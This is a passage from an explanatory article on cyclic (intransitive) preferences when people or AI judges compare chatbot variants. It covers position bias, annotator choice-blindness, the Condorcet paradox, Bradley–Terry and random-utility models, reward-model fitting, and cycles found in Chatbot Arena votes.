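Earlier rounds can therefore change a later vote if the same person judges both. Suppose a challenger is slightly more accurate than the incumbent but much colder in tone, and loses. The next challenger is also more accurate, but only a little colder. After the first comparison, the judge may see that as a small loss of warmth for the gain in accuracy. This can't happen if a different person judges each round. People can also repeat earlier choices because they remember them. When Huber and colleagues retested 93 of their students two weeks later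 without the decoys, the target's share differed by only three points, which they attributed to students repeating their earlier answers.

Brackets of four give earlier options more chances to affect later votes. On DesignArena, the voter has seen all four designs by the third battle. If design B is plainly a worse version of A, its loss to A in the opening battle might help A against C later. The experiments with pictures and drinks make this seem unlikely for designs, which people judge by eye. Voters might also judge a trade-off by contrast with earlier ones, but the clearest evidence for that comes from options described with numbers too.

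Regular users may recognize the incumbent's usual tone or layout even when a blind vote hides the model's name. This familiarity could help either the incumbent or the challenger, because some users will prefer what they know and others will like a change. A developer could test for this effect by comparing the votes of new and regular users.

Position on the screen can matter even for someone who votes only once. Wu describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The bias could be smaller, or favor the left, on a page where people vote between two chatbot answers.

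Even a modest position bias could create a false cycle in a winner-stays loop. Suppose A, B and C are identical, but one voter in five always picks the answer on the left. The other four-fifths split evenly, so the left side gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the votes. If the page always puts the challenger on the left, C beats A with 60%, B beats C with 60%, and A then beats B with 60%. The developer sees the same cycle as in the running example, even though the variants are identical. Random placement solves this because each variant is on the left half the time, which returns the result to 50%. But some voters still ignore the content, so real differences between variants will look smaller than they are.

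### How stable judgments of AI text are

A simple way to measure how stable people's judgments are is to ask them the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes such a test in its study of chatbots that use personal information about their users. Ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons, with identical questions and answers, and could not see their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

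A judge with a fixed preference who errs one time in five would produce exactly this rate. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which gives

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The same error rate would make 16% of triples look cyclic, by the earlier calculation for a noisy judge. But other explanations fit the disagreements equally well. Some people may have changed their minds, and others may have been close to indifferent. The scale also allowed "about the same", so not every disagreement was a full reversal. However, the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so judgments of two consecutive chatbot builds, which may differ much less, could be less stable.

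Wu adapted a method from experiments on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has switched what they chose. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had picked, alone on a new page, and asked why they had picked it. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that called it the annotator's choice. The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

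Some annotators then defended an answer they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

Annotators who failed to notice a swap may still have had a preference. They had read both answers before choosing, and they may have had good reasons that they soon forgot. They may also have trusted the page more than their memory. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the written explanation clearly objected to it, but nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also fitted the original choice better than the answer on display. Wu would have had to ask the annotators to choose again to find out whether their choices were stable.

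The experiment gives developers good reason not to rely on voters' comments to learn why a variant won, since people may justify an answer they rejected. The votes are safer in this respect, because an ordinary voting site records each choice before anyone could switch it.

Wu also examined how wrong votes affect a reward model. Wu took a public set of about 160,000 human comparisons, reversed a random share of the labels that record the preferred answer in each pair, and trained two sizes of model on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. The usual measure, how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were reversed.

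The arithmetic of the running example helps explain this. If 30% of all votes are reversed at random, a variant with 60% support receives

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%.

It still wins, but by much less, and a developer would need about six times as many votes to be equally sure. All three majorities in the cycle shrink in the same way, so random errors of this kind would not remove or reverse the cycle. At 50% the votes contain no information, and Wu's models then did no better than chance at picking good answers from a batch, although the scores they gave their picks kept rising as the batch grew.

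Errors are more harmful when they fall on close calls. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is a concern when comparing similar variants, where close calls are common. The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong in practice, because Wu introduced the label errors separately and deliberately.

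Judgments vary between people as well as within one person. Wu's annotators agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from careless votes, but careful people can also want different things from the same answer.

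## How pooling consistent judges produces cycles among AI models

The five voters with different rankings showed that a group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. This is called the Condorcet paradox, after the French mathematician who studied majority votes in the 1780s. Developers often pool votes from many people who want different things from a chatbot, so the paradox could affect their results even if every voter is careful.

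### Three groups of users

Suppose that users agree on how accurate, warm and brief three variants are, on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A third of the users care most about accuracy, a third about warmth and a third about brevity. Each user adds up a variant's ratings, counting the favorite feature twice. The totals are:

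| | Accuracy group | Warmth group | Brevity group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Each user therefore has a consistent ranking. But the accuracy and brevity groups prefer A to B, the accuracy and warmth groups prefer B to C, and the warmth and brevity groups prefer C to A. Each variant beats the next with two-thirds of the votes.

The three shares add up to 2, the maximum the triangle inequality allows, as they did for the adviser whose ranking changed from day to day.

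Real voters also make mistakes. If everyone votes against their own ranking one time in five, A's share against B becomes

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 60%.

The other two majorities shrink in the same way, which gives exactly the preference matrix of the running example.

The groups can differ in size. Only the warmth group prefers B to A, only the brevity group prefers C to B, and only the accuracy group prefers A to C, so the cycle holds as long as each group makes up less than half of the users. With 45% in the accuracy group, 30% in the warmth group and 25% in the brevity group, A beats B with 70%, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 55%. If the accuracy group grows past half, A beats both of the others and the cycle disappears. A voting site could gain or lose a cycle because its audience changed, even if the variants and each user's preferences stayed the same.

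Users who differ in only one respect can't produce a cycle like this. Suppose that the variants differ only in length, and that each user has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. If the users are ordered by ideal length, the middle user's favorite variant beats any longer one, because everyone with a shorter ideal agrees with the middle user. It beats any shorter one for the same reason. With three variants, that rules out a cycle.

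The paradox also applies when measurements take the place of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and finds at least one cycle among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects covered by the MMLU test. However, the search tried every set of three measures out of six, and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any of those sets. The result shows that cycles are easy to find this way, but not how often a sensible choice of measures would produce one.

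### When a single score fits the majorities

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask when a reward model can give the more popular of any two responses the higher score, however small the margin. They prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

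A reward model's scores can't reproduce a cycle, as the discussion of Tversky's model showed. If there is no cycle, suitable scores always exist. To find them, we can start from any response and keep moving to one that beats the current one. We never return to an earlier response, so we must reach one that nothing beats. We can give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

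Checking sets of three is enough, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Liu and colleagues also study how often cycles occur. Three responses have six possible rankings, and about 6% of all ways to divide a population among the six produce a cycle. For larger sets, they assume that each labeler (a person who compares responses) has a strict ranking, drawn at random and independently of the others. In the simplest case every ranking is equally likely. With at least three labelers and *n* responses, they prove that

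P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − *c*₁*e*^(−*c*₂*n*),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. A cycle somewhere therefore becomes nearly certain as the responses multiply.

Cycles become more likely as responses are added because the number of trios grows. Three labelers can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If all 216 are equally likely, a trio has a one in 18 chance of being cyclic. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate trios, and the chance that none of these is cyclic is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The same 300 responses also form millions of other trios that could be cyclic.

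Assuming that all rankings are equally likely is unrealistic, since it means no response is better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeler picks the top response with a probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second from those that remain in the same way, and so on. A cycle still becomes nearly certain if the weights stay between two fixed limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

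Whether cycles appear in the Luce model depends heavily on the number of labelers. The chance that a labeler prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weights as strengths. If enough people voted on a fixed set of responses with different weights, the response with the larger weight would win each comparison, and there would be no cycle. The theorem applies when the panel stays the same size while the number of responses grows. A cycle in the panel's majority votes is real for that panel, but it isn't evidence of a cycle in the population the panel came from. By contrast, the three groups of users would still produce a cycle however many people voted.

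Because the weights are limited, new responses keep falling within the same range of quality, so more and more pairs are nearly tied. This is a poor description of chatbots from different companies, since some are much better than others. It is more plausible for thousands of answers from one model, or for a long series of slightly modified builds, especially if only a few people judge them.

### A cycle somewhere and a cycle at the top

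A cycle doesn't always prevent people from agreeing on the best variant. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, here called W, X, Y and Z. X beats Y with 51% of votes, Y beats Z with 51%, and Z beats X with 54%. But W beats X with 53%, Y with 52% and Z with 51%, so it is a Condorcet winner. No set of scores can reproduce all six majorities, but anyone who only wants the most popular response can still choose W.

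In the running example, the cycle is at the top. Adding a fourth variant that loses to A, B and C would not change the cycle, so choosing a winner would still require a rule for cycles.

Under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but much more slowly. With three labelers, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many responses. With more labelers, the rate comes closer to 1/*n*. A set of responses can therefore be almost certain to contain a cycle and still have a fair chance of having a Condorcet winner. These rates also assume a fixed number of labelers.

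### Telling a cycle from noise

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith found a quick way to count cycles. Suppose that people have compared every pair of *n* variants, with no ties, and that variant *i* has beaten *s*ᵢ others. The number of cyclic trios, or circular triads, is

*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term is the total number of trios. In every trio without a cycle, exactly one variant beats the other two, and variant *i* does this in *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2 trios. Subtracting these trios for every variant leaves the cyclic ones.

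In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues use this count to check AI judges. They divide it by the largest possible number of cyclic trios for *n* options, which is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if *n* is even, and subtract the result from 1. The resulting coefficient of consistency is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible. Tversky's Subject 1 has 10 − 5 = 5 cyclic trios, the maximum for five options, so the coefficient is 0.

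The coefficient doesn't show where a cycle is. In one set of four variants, W beats X, Y and Z, which form a cycle, so the win counts are 3, 1, 1 and 1. In another, A, B and C form a cycle and each beats a fourth variant, so the counts are 2, 2, 2 and 0. Both sets have a coefficient of 0.5, but only the first has a Condorcet winner.

It also can't show whether a cycle is due to chance. If people decided by flipping a coin, the three comparisons in a trio would have eight equally likely results, and two of the eight are cycles. The rate of cycles would be 25%. Even a consistent trio comes close to this rate if each pair gets a single vote. Suppose A beats B with a probability of 60%, B beats C with 60%, and A beats C with 70%. The calculation is the same as for a noisy judge, but with a different error rate for the A–C pair:

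0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 22%.

The true cycle in the running example produces a cyclic result in 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of single-vote trials, which is hardly more. The difference becomes obvious only with many votes on each pair:

| How often the results form a cycle | One vote per pair | Majority of 101 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% |
| Consistent trio (60%, 60%, 70%) | 22% | under 0.1% |
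| Running example | 28% | 94% |

More votes don't help when two variants are equally likely to win each vote, because there is no majority to find. When several variants are nearly equal, some groups of three will therefore appear cyclic at any sample size.

A cycle is convincing only if all three majorities are clearly above 50%. If one of them could be a tie or a narrow loss, the votes also fit an ordinary ranking. At 95% confidence, it takes about 100 votes to distinguish 60% from an even split, 400 for 55%, and 9,600 for 51%. Researchers also have to allow for the number of trios they searched, because twenty models form 1,140 trios, and a few cycles can appear by chance if many of the models are close. To do this, they can fit a ranking model to the votes, use it to simulate new votes many times, and check whether the real votes contain more cycles than the simulated ones.

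### Cycles in people's votes on AI models

The operators of Chatbot Arena released 33,000 conversations with votes in July 2023, covering 20 models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) found a cycle among three of the models. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat chatglm-6b by 20 votes, chatglm-6b beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy by two votes, and gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two votes.

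Two of these three majorities are well within sampling error. A lead of two would have become a tie if one voter had switched. Even the lead of 20 is statistically significant only if the pair received no more than about 100 votes, not counting ties. All three models were also in the lower half of the rankings, far from GPT-4, which beat every other model.

Gharat and colleagues report the same cycle, but they used the same votes, so their result isn't independent confirmation. They also found a cycle in Arena's votes on models' answers to questions about images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Again there was a Condorcet winner above the cycle, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In votes on AI-made videos, three models also formed a cycle below a Condorcet winner.

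The vision cycle might be real, but Gharat and colleagues treated the recorded vote shares as the true win probabilities, which ignores sampling error. The same is true of the narrow cycle they found among image generators. All seven datasets had a Condorcet winner, but the researchers often left out models. For their cost experiments, they kept only models with public prices, which left as few as five in a dataset. A small set is more likely to have a Condorcet winner than the full set of models on a site.

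Arena often has too few votes per pair of models to settle such questions. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about the site, reports around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. That averages fewer than 200 votes per pair, enough to distinguish a majority of about 57% from an even split. But the site directs more votes to pairs of similar models, which helps because a cycle's weakest majority is likely to be between similar models.

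In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) avoids this problem by testing many pairs together. The test uses log odds, the logarithm of a model's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. If a Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the log odds would add up to zero around any loop of models. In the running example, each step of the loop contributes log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, for a total of 1.22. Xing measured the share of the variation in log odds that no set of scores could reproduce.

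Xing started with 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Removing ties, and then pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation. To find out how much of this was noise, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The simulations averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2%.

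Xing's test is stronger evidence than any of the individual cycles, but it supports a weaker claim. It shows that one score per model doesn't fully explain the votes, not that any three models form a majority cycle. If A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each with 60% of votes, the majorities would follow a perfect ranking. Yet the test would still count this case, because the log odds around the loop add up to 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41, rather than the zero that a single score per model would require. The misfit is also small, since a single score accounts for about 96% of the variation.

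Xing suggests that the misfit could come from limited attention, because voters notice some differences between answers more easily than others. Inattention alone pulls a vote share toward 50% but not past it, so it could distort the sizes of majorities without creating a majority cycle. Pooling votes from different users could both distort the sizes and create a cycle. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes across people and requests may explain the result, and the data aren't enough to tell the two causes apart.

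### AI systems as judges

Developers also use language models to compare outputs, which makes it easy to collect all three comparisons in a trio. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models judge answers to the same instructions from trios of chatbots. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results to reduce position bias. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the quality gap, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

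These cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, leaving none of the 1,140 trios among 20 chatbots cyclic. Pooling can therefore remove cycles as well as create them. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on one instruction, and has the opposite preferences on another, the two cycles cancel out. In the Condorcet paradox, the rankings combine into a cycle because they are all rotations of the same order.

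*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions and reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. This study and the GPT-4-Turbo study count different things, so their results don't show that GPT-4o is about as consistent as GPT-4-Turbo.

One difference between definitions of the cycle rate is which trios they count. Jahan and colleagues treat a trio as untestable if B beats both A and C, since the result between A and C then can't complete a cycle. For a judge that flips coins, the cycle rate is 25% if all trios count, 33% if only those trios are excluded, and 50% if trios in which B loses to both are excluded too.

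The studies also differ in how they reached each verdict. Jahan and colleagues asked three times and took the majority answer, which reduces random errors but not a preference for whichever answer comes first. Xu and colleagues addressed that bias by averaging over both orders. The studies also had their judges compare different answers, and the results for GPT-4-Turbo show that the rate can double when the options are closer in quality. All these judges are older models, so neither set of rates describes current ones.

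A judge can produce few cycles and still change its rankings from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge drawing a new random ranking for every run would never produce a cycle within a run, while one repeating the same cycle every time would be stable but inconsistent. They tested language models on deciding which homeless households or emergency patients should get help first. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed the least from run to run.

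In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured intransitivity another way, by finding groups in which a chain of wins leads from every member to every other. They used these groups to remove comparisons that cause cycles from the training data for AI judges. Human annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the removed comparisons and 52.6% of the rest, so many of the cycles seem to come from pairs that people also find hard to judge.

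## The Bradley–Terry model, random utility, and what they rule out

The Bradley–Terry model gives each variant a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. It is one of several models of noisy choice that psychologists, statisticians and economists developed over about fifty years. The most general of these allows cycles, as long as the majorities are not too large.

### Four models of a noisy choice

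In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed quality, but that a person's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. Thurstone assumed that the variation follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If it is equally large for every option and independent between options, then

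P(A over B) = Φ(*d*).

Here *d* is the gap in quality between A and B, in units of the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ(*d*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *d*. A win probability of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.253. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A is 0.507 ahead of C and beats it 69.4% of the time.

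The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used a different formula for chess tournaments in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen ways to arrive at it. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(A over B) = *a*/(*a* + *b*),

so the odds that A beats B are *a* to *b*. With strengths of 9 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. A's odds against C are 9 to 4, which is 69.2%. Any two of the win probabilities fix the third. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the formula: if A beats B with probability *p* and B beats C with probability *q*, A must beat C with probability *pq*/(1 + 2*pq* − *p* − *q*).

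Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model are hard to tell apart in practice. Their predictions for A against C differ by only 0.2 percentage points here. Even if A beat B 90% of the time and B beat C 90% of the time, Thurstone's model would predict that A beats C 99.5% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model would predict 98.8%.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula from a rule about larger sets of options. Under his choice axiom, removing some options must not change the odds among the rest. Suppose people choose among all three variants at once, and A gets 9/19 of the choices, B 6/19 and C 4/19. If C is removed, A and B must still split the choices 9 to 6, so A gets 60%. When choices follow this rule, each option can be assigned a strength, and the probabilities for two options are given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

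Henry Block and Jacob Marschak dropped almost all of these assumptions in 1960. They let each option's utility vary in any way from one occasion to the next, including together with the utilities of other options. The person always picks the option with the highest utility, and ties never occur. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) restates their main result that such utilities give the same win probabilities as rankings drawn at random. This holds because sorting the utilities on any occasion gives a ranking, and any ranking becomes a set of utilities if the top option gets the largest number, the next option the second largest, and so on. This random utility model fits both the adviser whose favorite meeting place changed with her teaching schedule and the five voters with different rankings.

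### How Gumbel noise gives the reward-model formula

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden made random utility practical by splitting each utility into a fixed part and random noise. The result is Thurstone's model when the noise is independent and normal with equal variance, and the Bradley–Terry model when the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided.

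In 1967, Thompson and Singh proposed a psychological reason to expect Gumbel noise, according to Hamilton and colleagues. Suppose that many small stimuli contribute to each impression. If people respond to the average of these stimuli, the impressions are roughly normally distributed. If they respond only to the strongest one, the impressions follow a Gumbel distribution for many common types of stimuli.

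To derive the formula, suppose that the impression of A is ln *a* plus Gumbel noise. The chance that it is at most *x* is then exp(−*ae*^(−*x*)). Now replace each impression *x* with *t* = *e*^(−*x*), so that the strongest impression becomes the smallest *t*. The chance that A's value exceeds *t* is *e*^(−*at*). This is also the chance of waiting longer than *t* for an event that happens at rate *a*, such as the next phone call to an office. A beats B if A's event comes first:

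P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ *ae*^(−*at*) · *e*^(−*bt*) d*t* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The first factor is the probability density of A's event at time *t*, and the second is the chance that B's event has not happened by then.

Write *r*(A) for ln *a* and *r*(B) for ln *b*. The formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Reward models use this version. The developer adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this is logistic regression on score differences. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to the scores of all answers to the same prompt changes no prediction. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it may not mean the same for two different prompts.

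Some developers skip the separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the most common alternative, direct preference optimization, also uses the Bradley–Terry formula. The score it gives an answer depends on how much more likely the newly trained model is to write that answer than the original model was. The method therefore has the same limits as the Bradley–Terry model.

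### What each model rules out

The Bradley–Terry model is the most restrictive of the four. Multiplying the odds around a loop gives (*a*/*b*) × (*b*/*c*) × (*c*/*a*) = 1, and therefore

P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(B over A) · P(C over B) · P(A over C).

This is the product rule. If people vote once on each pair, the three votes can still form a cycle by chance, but the rule requires cycles in the two directions to be equally likely. In the running example, the left side is 0.6³ = 0.216 and the right side is 0.4³ = 0.064, so it violates the rule. Xing tested the same rule on Chatbot Arena votes by checking whether the log odds around a loop add up to zero, which is equivalent to the odds multiplying to 1.

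The model also implies strong stochastic transitivity. If *a* is at least *b* and *b* is at least *c*, then *a*/*c* is at least as large as both *a*/*b* and *b*/*c*. Thurstone's model has the same property because its gaps add up, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes. Thurstone's model doesn't follow the product rule exactly, but the departures are usually too small to detect.

General random utility requires neither strong nor weak stochastic transitivity. It does require the triangle inequality, which Regenwetter's team used to test for cyclic preferences. Under this inequality, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to at most 2. This is because any single ranking agrees with at most two of those three results, and the sum of the probabilities is the average number of agreements over the mixture of rankings.

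If three chatbots form a cycle and their majorities average more than two-thirds, the votes therefore can't come from any mixture of consistent rankings. For example, if each chatbot beat the next with 70% of votes, the majorities would add up to 2.1, above the limit of 2, and differences between users could not explain the result. Mistakes still could, if people made many more of them on one pair than on the other two.

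| | Product rule | Strong stochastic transitivity | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | required | required | required | required |
| Thurstone's model | not required | required | required | required |
| General random utility | not required | not required | not required | required |
| Running example | fails | fails | fails | holds |

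The limit is looser for longer cycles. A ranking can agree with all but one of the steps in a cycle, so the majorities can average up to 75% in a cycle of four and up to 90% in a cycle of ten. Large majorities therefore don't rule out a long cycle. Even if every voter had a consistent ranking, ten variants could each beat the next with 90% of the votes, and the last could beat the first by the same margin.

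For up to five variants, some mixture of rankings produces exactly the given win probabilities if and only if every set of three satisfies the triangle inequality. With six or more variants, further conditions apply, and their number grows quickly. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* cites a count of at least 488 million for eight options.

### Fitting one score per variant to a cycle

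To fit the Bradley–Terry model, statisticians find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Hamilton and colleagues show that with these strengths, each variant's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Given how often each pair met, the fit depends only on each variant's total number of wins.

A cycle can therefore exist and not show up in the scores. Suppose one voter switches from A to B, another from B to C, and a third from C to A. Each variant gains one vote and loses one, so the fitted strengths stay the same, but the cycle is slightly weaker. Enough switches of this kind would reverse the cycle without changing the scores.

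If each pair in the running example gets 100 votes, every variant wins 60 votes against one opponent and 40 against the other. All three win 100 of their 200 votes, so their fitted strengths are equal. The model therefore predicts 50% for each pair, which is off by ten points.

Now suppose that nobody compares C with A. A wins 60 of its 100 votes, B wins 100 of 200, and C wins 40 of 100. Strengths of 9, 6 and 4 fit these results exactly. The model then predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when A would win only 40%. Only votes comparing A with C could reveal the error.

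The result changes gradually as people compare A and C more often. In this table, A–B and B–C always get 100 votes each:

| Votes between A and C | Predicted share for A against C | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | A, B, C |
| 10 | 65% | A, B, C |
| 50 | 55% | A, B, C |
| 100 | 50% | three-way tie |
| 200 | 46% | C, B, A |

The true share is 40% in every row. Collecting ten times as many votes on every pair would not change the predictions or the rankings.

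Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that whenever the true win probabilities don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores minimize an average of the errors, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. A pair that people rarely compare therefore has little influence on the scores, however large its error.

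### How the ranking depends on who meets whom

The choice of which pairs to compare can even determine which variant ranks first. In the running example, leaving out the comparison between A and C gives the ranking A, B, C. Leaving out A and B gives B, C, A, and leaving out B and C gives C, A, B.

An uneven schedule can also give the wrong ranking when there is no cycle. Take four variants with these win probabilities, where each row shows how one variant fares against the others:

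| | against W | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| X | 45% | – | 55% | 90% |
| Y | 40% | 45% | – | 60% |
| Z | 10% | 10% | 40% | – |

These results satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and the order is clearly W, X, Y, Z. But suppose people compare only W with Y, Y with Z, and X with Z. With Z's strength set to 1, the model gives Y a strength of 1.5, W 2.25 and X 9. It ranks X first and predicts that X beats W 80% of the time, although W actually wins that comparison. This happens because X was compared only with the weakest variant, which it beat easily, while W was compared only with a fairly strong one.

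Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove that this problem disappears if every pair is equally likely to meet. With enough votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking then matches the ranking by average win rate (the Borda score), which is correct whenever strong stochastic transitivity holds. If only weak stochastic transitivity holds, the ranking may be wrong even when every pair is equally likely to meet.

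Developers can correct an uneven schedule by estimating each win probability first and then giving all pairs the same weight, but only if every pair has some votes. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines such scores by choosing those whose differences come closest to the log odds. These scores exist even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, and the three chatbots would tie however many votes each pair received.

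Winner-stays selection leaves many such gaps. If every challenger meets only the current incumbent, and losers never return, the comparisons contain no loops. A Bradley–Terry model can then match any set of results perfectly, unless one variant gets every vote in a matchup. If ten challengers in a row each replace the incumbent with 55% of the votes, the model predicts that the newest variant beats the original 88% of the time. This prediction could be badly wrong, and a developer would have to compare the two directly to find out.

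Even when the Bradley–Terry model is true, the schedule of comparisons affects the estimated strengths. A variant that has won all its votes so far gets an infinite estimate, because any finite strength would make a perfect record less likely. For finite estimates, Hamilton and colleagues require that however we divide the variants into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Developers often add a penalty for large strengths, which keeps the estimates finite but pulls them toward one another. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) explains that when there are many variants, whether the estimates approach the true strengths also depends on which pairs people compare.

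### Red buses, blue buses and copies

Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives, and a standard example shows why it can be unrealistic. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in color. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options gets a third. Driving therefore falls from 50% to 33%. The commuter would much more likely still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

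The error comes from giving each bus its own independent random draw, so that two buses have two chances to beat the car. But a reason to take the bus on a particular morning, such as heavy traffic, applies to both buses. A general random utility model can represent this. Suppose the commuter ranks the car first on half of all mornings and ranks both buses above it, in random order, on the other half. Adding the blue bus then changes the odds of choosing the car over the red bus from even to two to one.

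Text has the same problem, because there are many ways to write nearly the same answer. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" as an option should not make people less likely to choose "dog", but models with Luce's property predict that it does.

Random utility still rules out some effects of the menu. An option ranked first among many is also ranked first in any smaller set that includes it, so adding options can't increase its share. In the experiments by Huber and colleagues, adding decoys violated this regularity condition, so no mixture of fixed rankings can explain the results.

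Pairwise votes avoid the bus problem in its original form. The car ties with each bus, and the buses tie with each other, so giving all three equal strength is correct for every pair. In a plain fit with enough votes, adding copies can change the scores only if the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly true.

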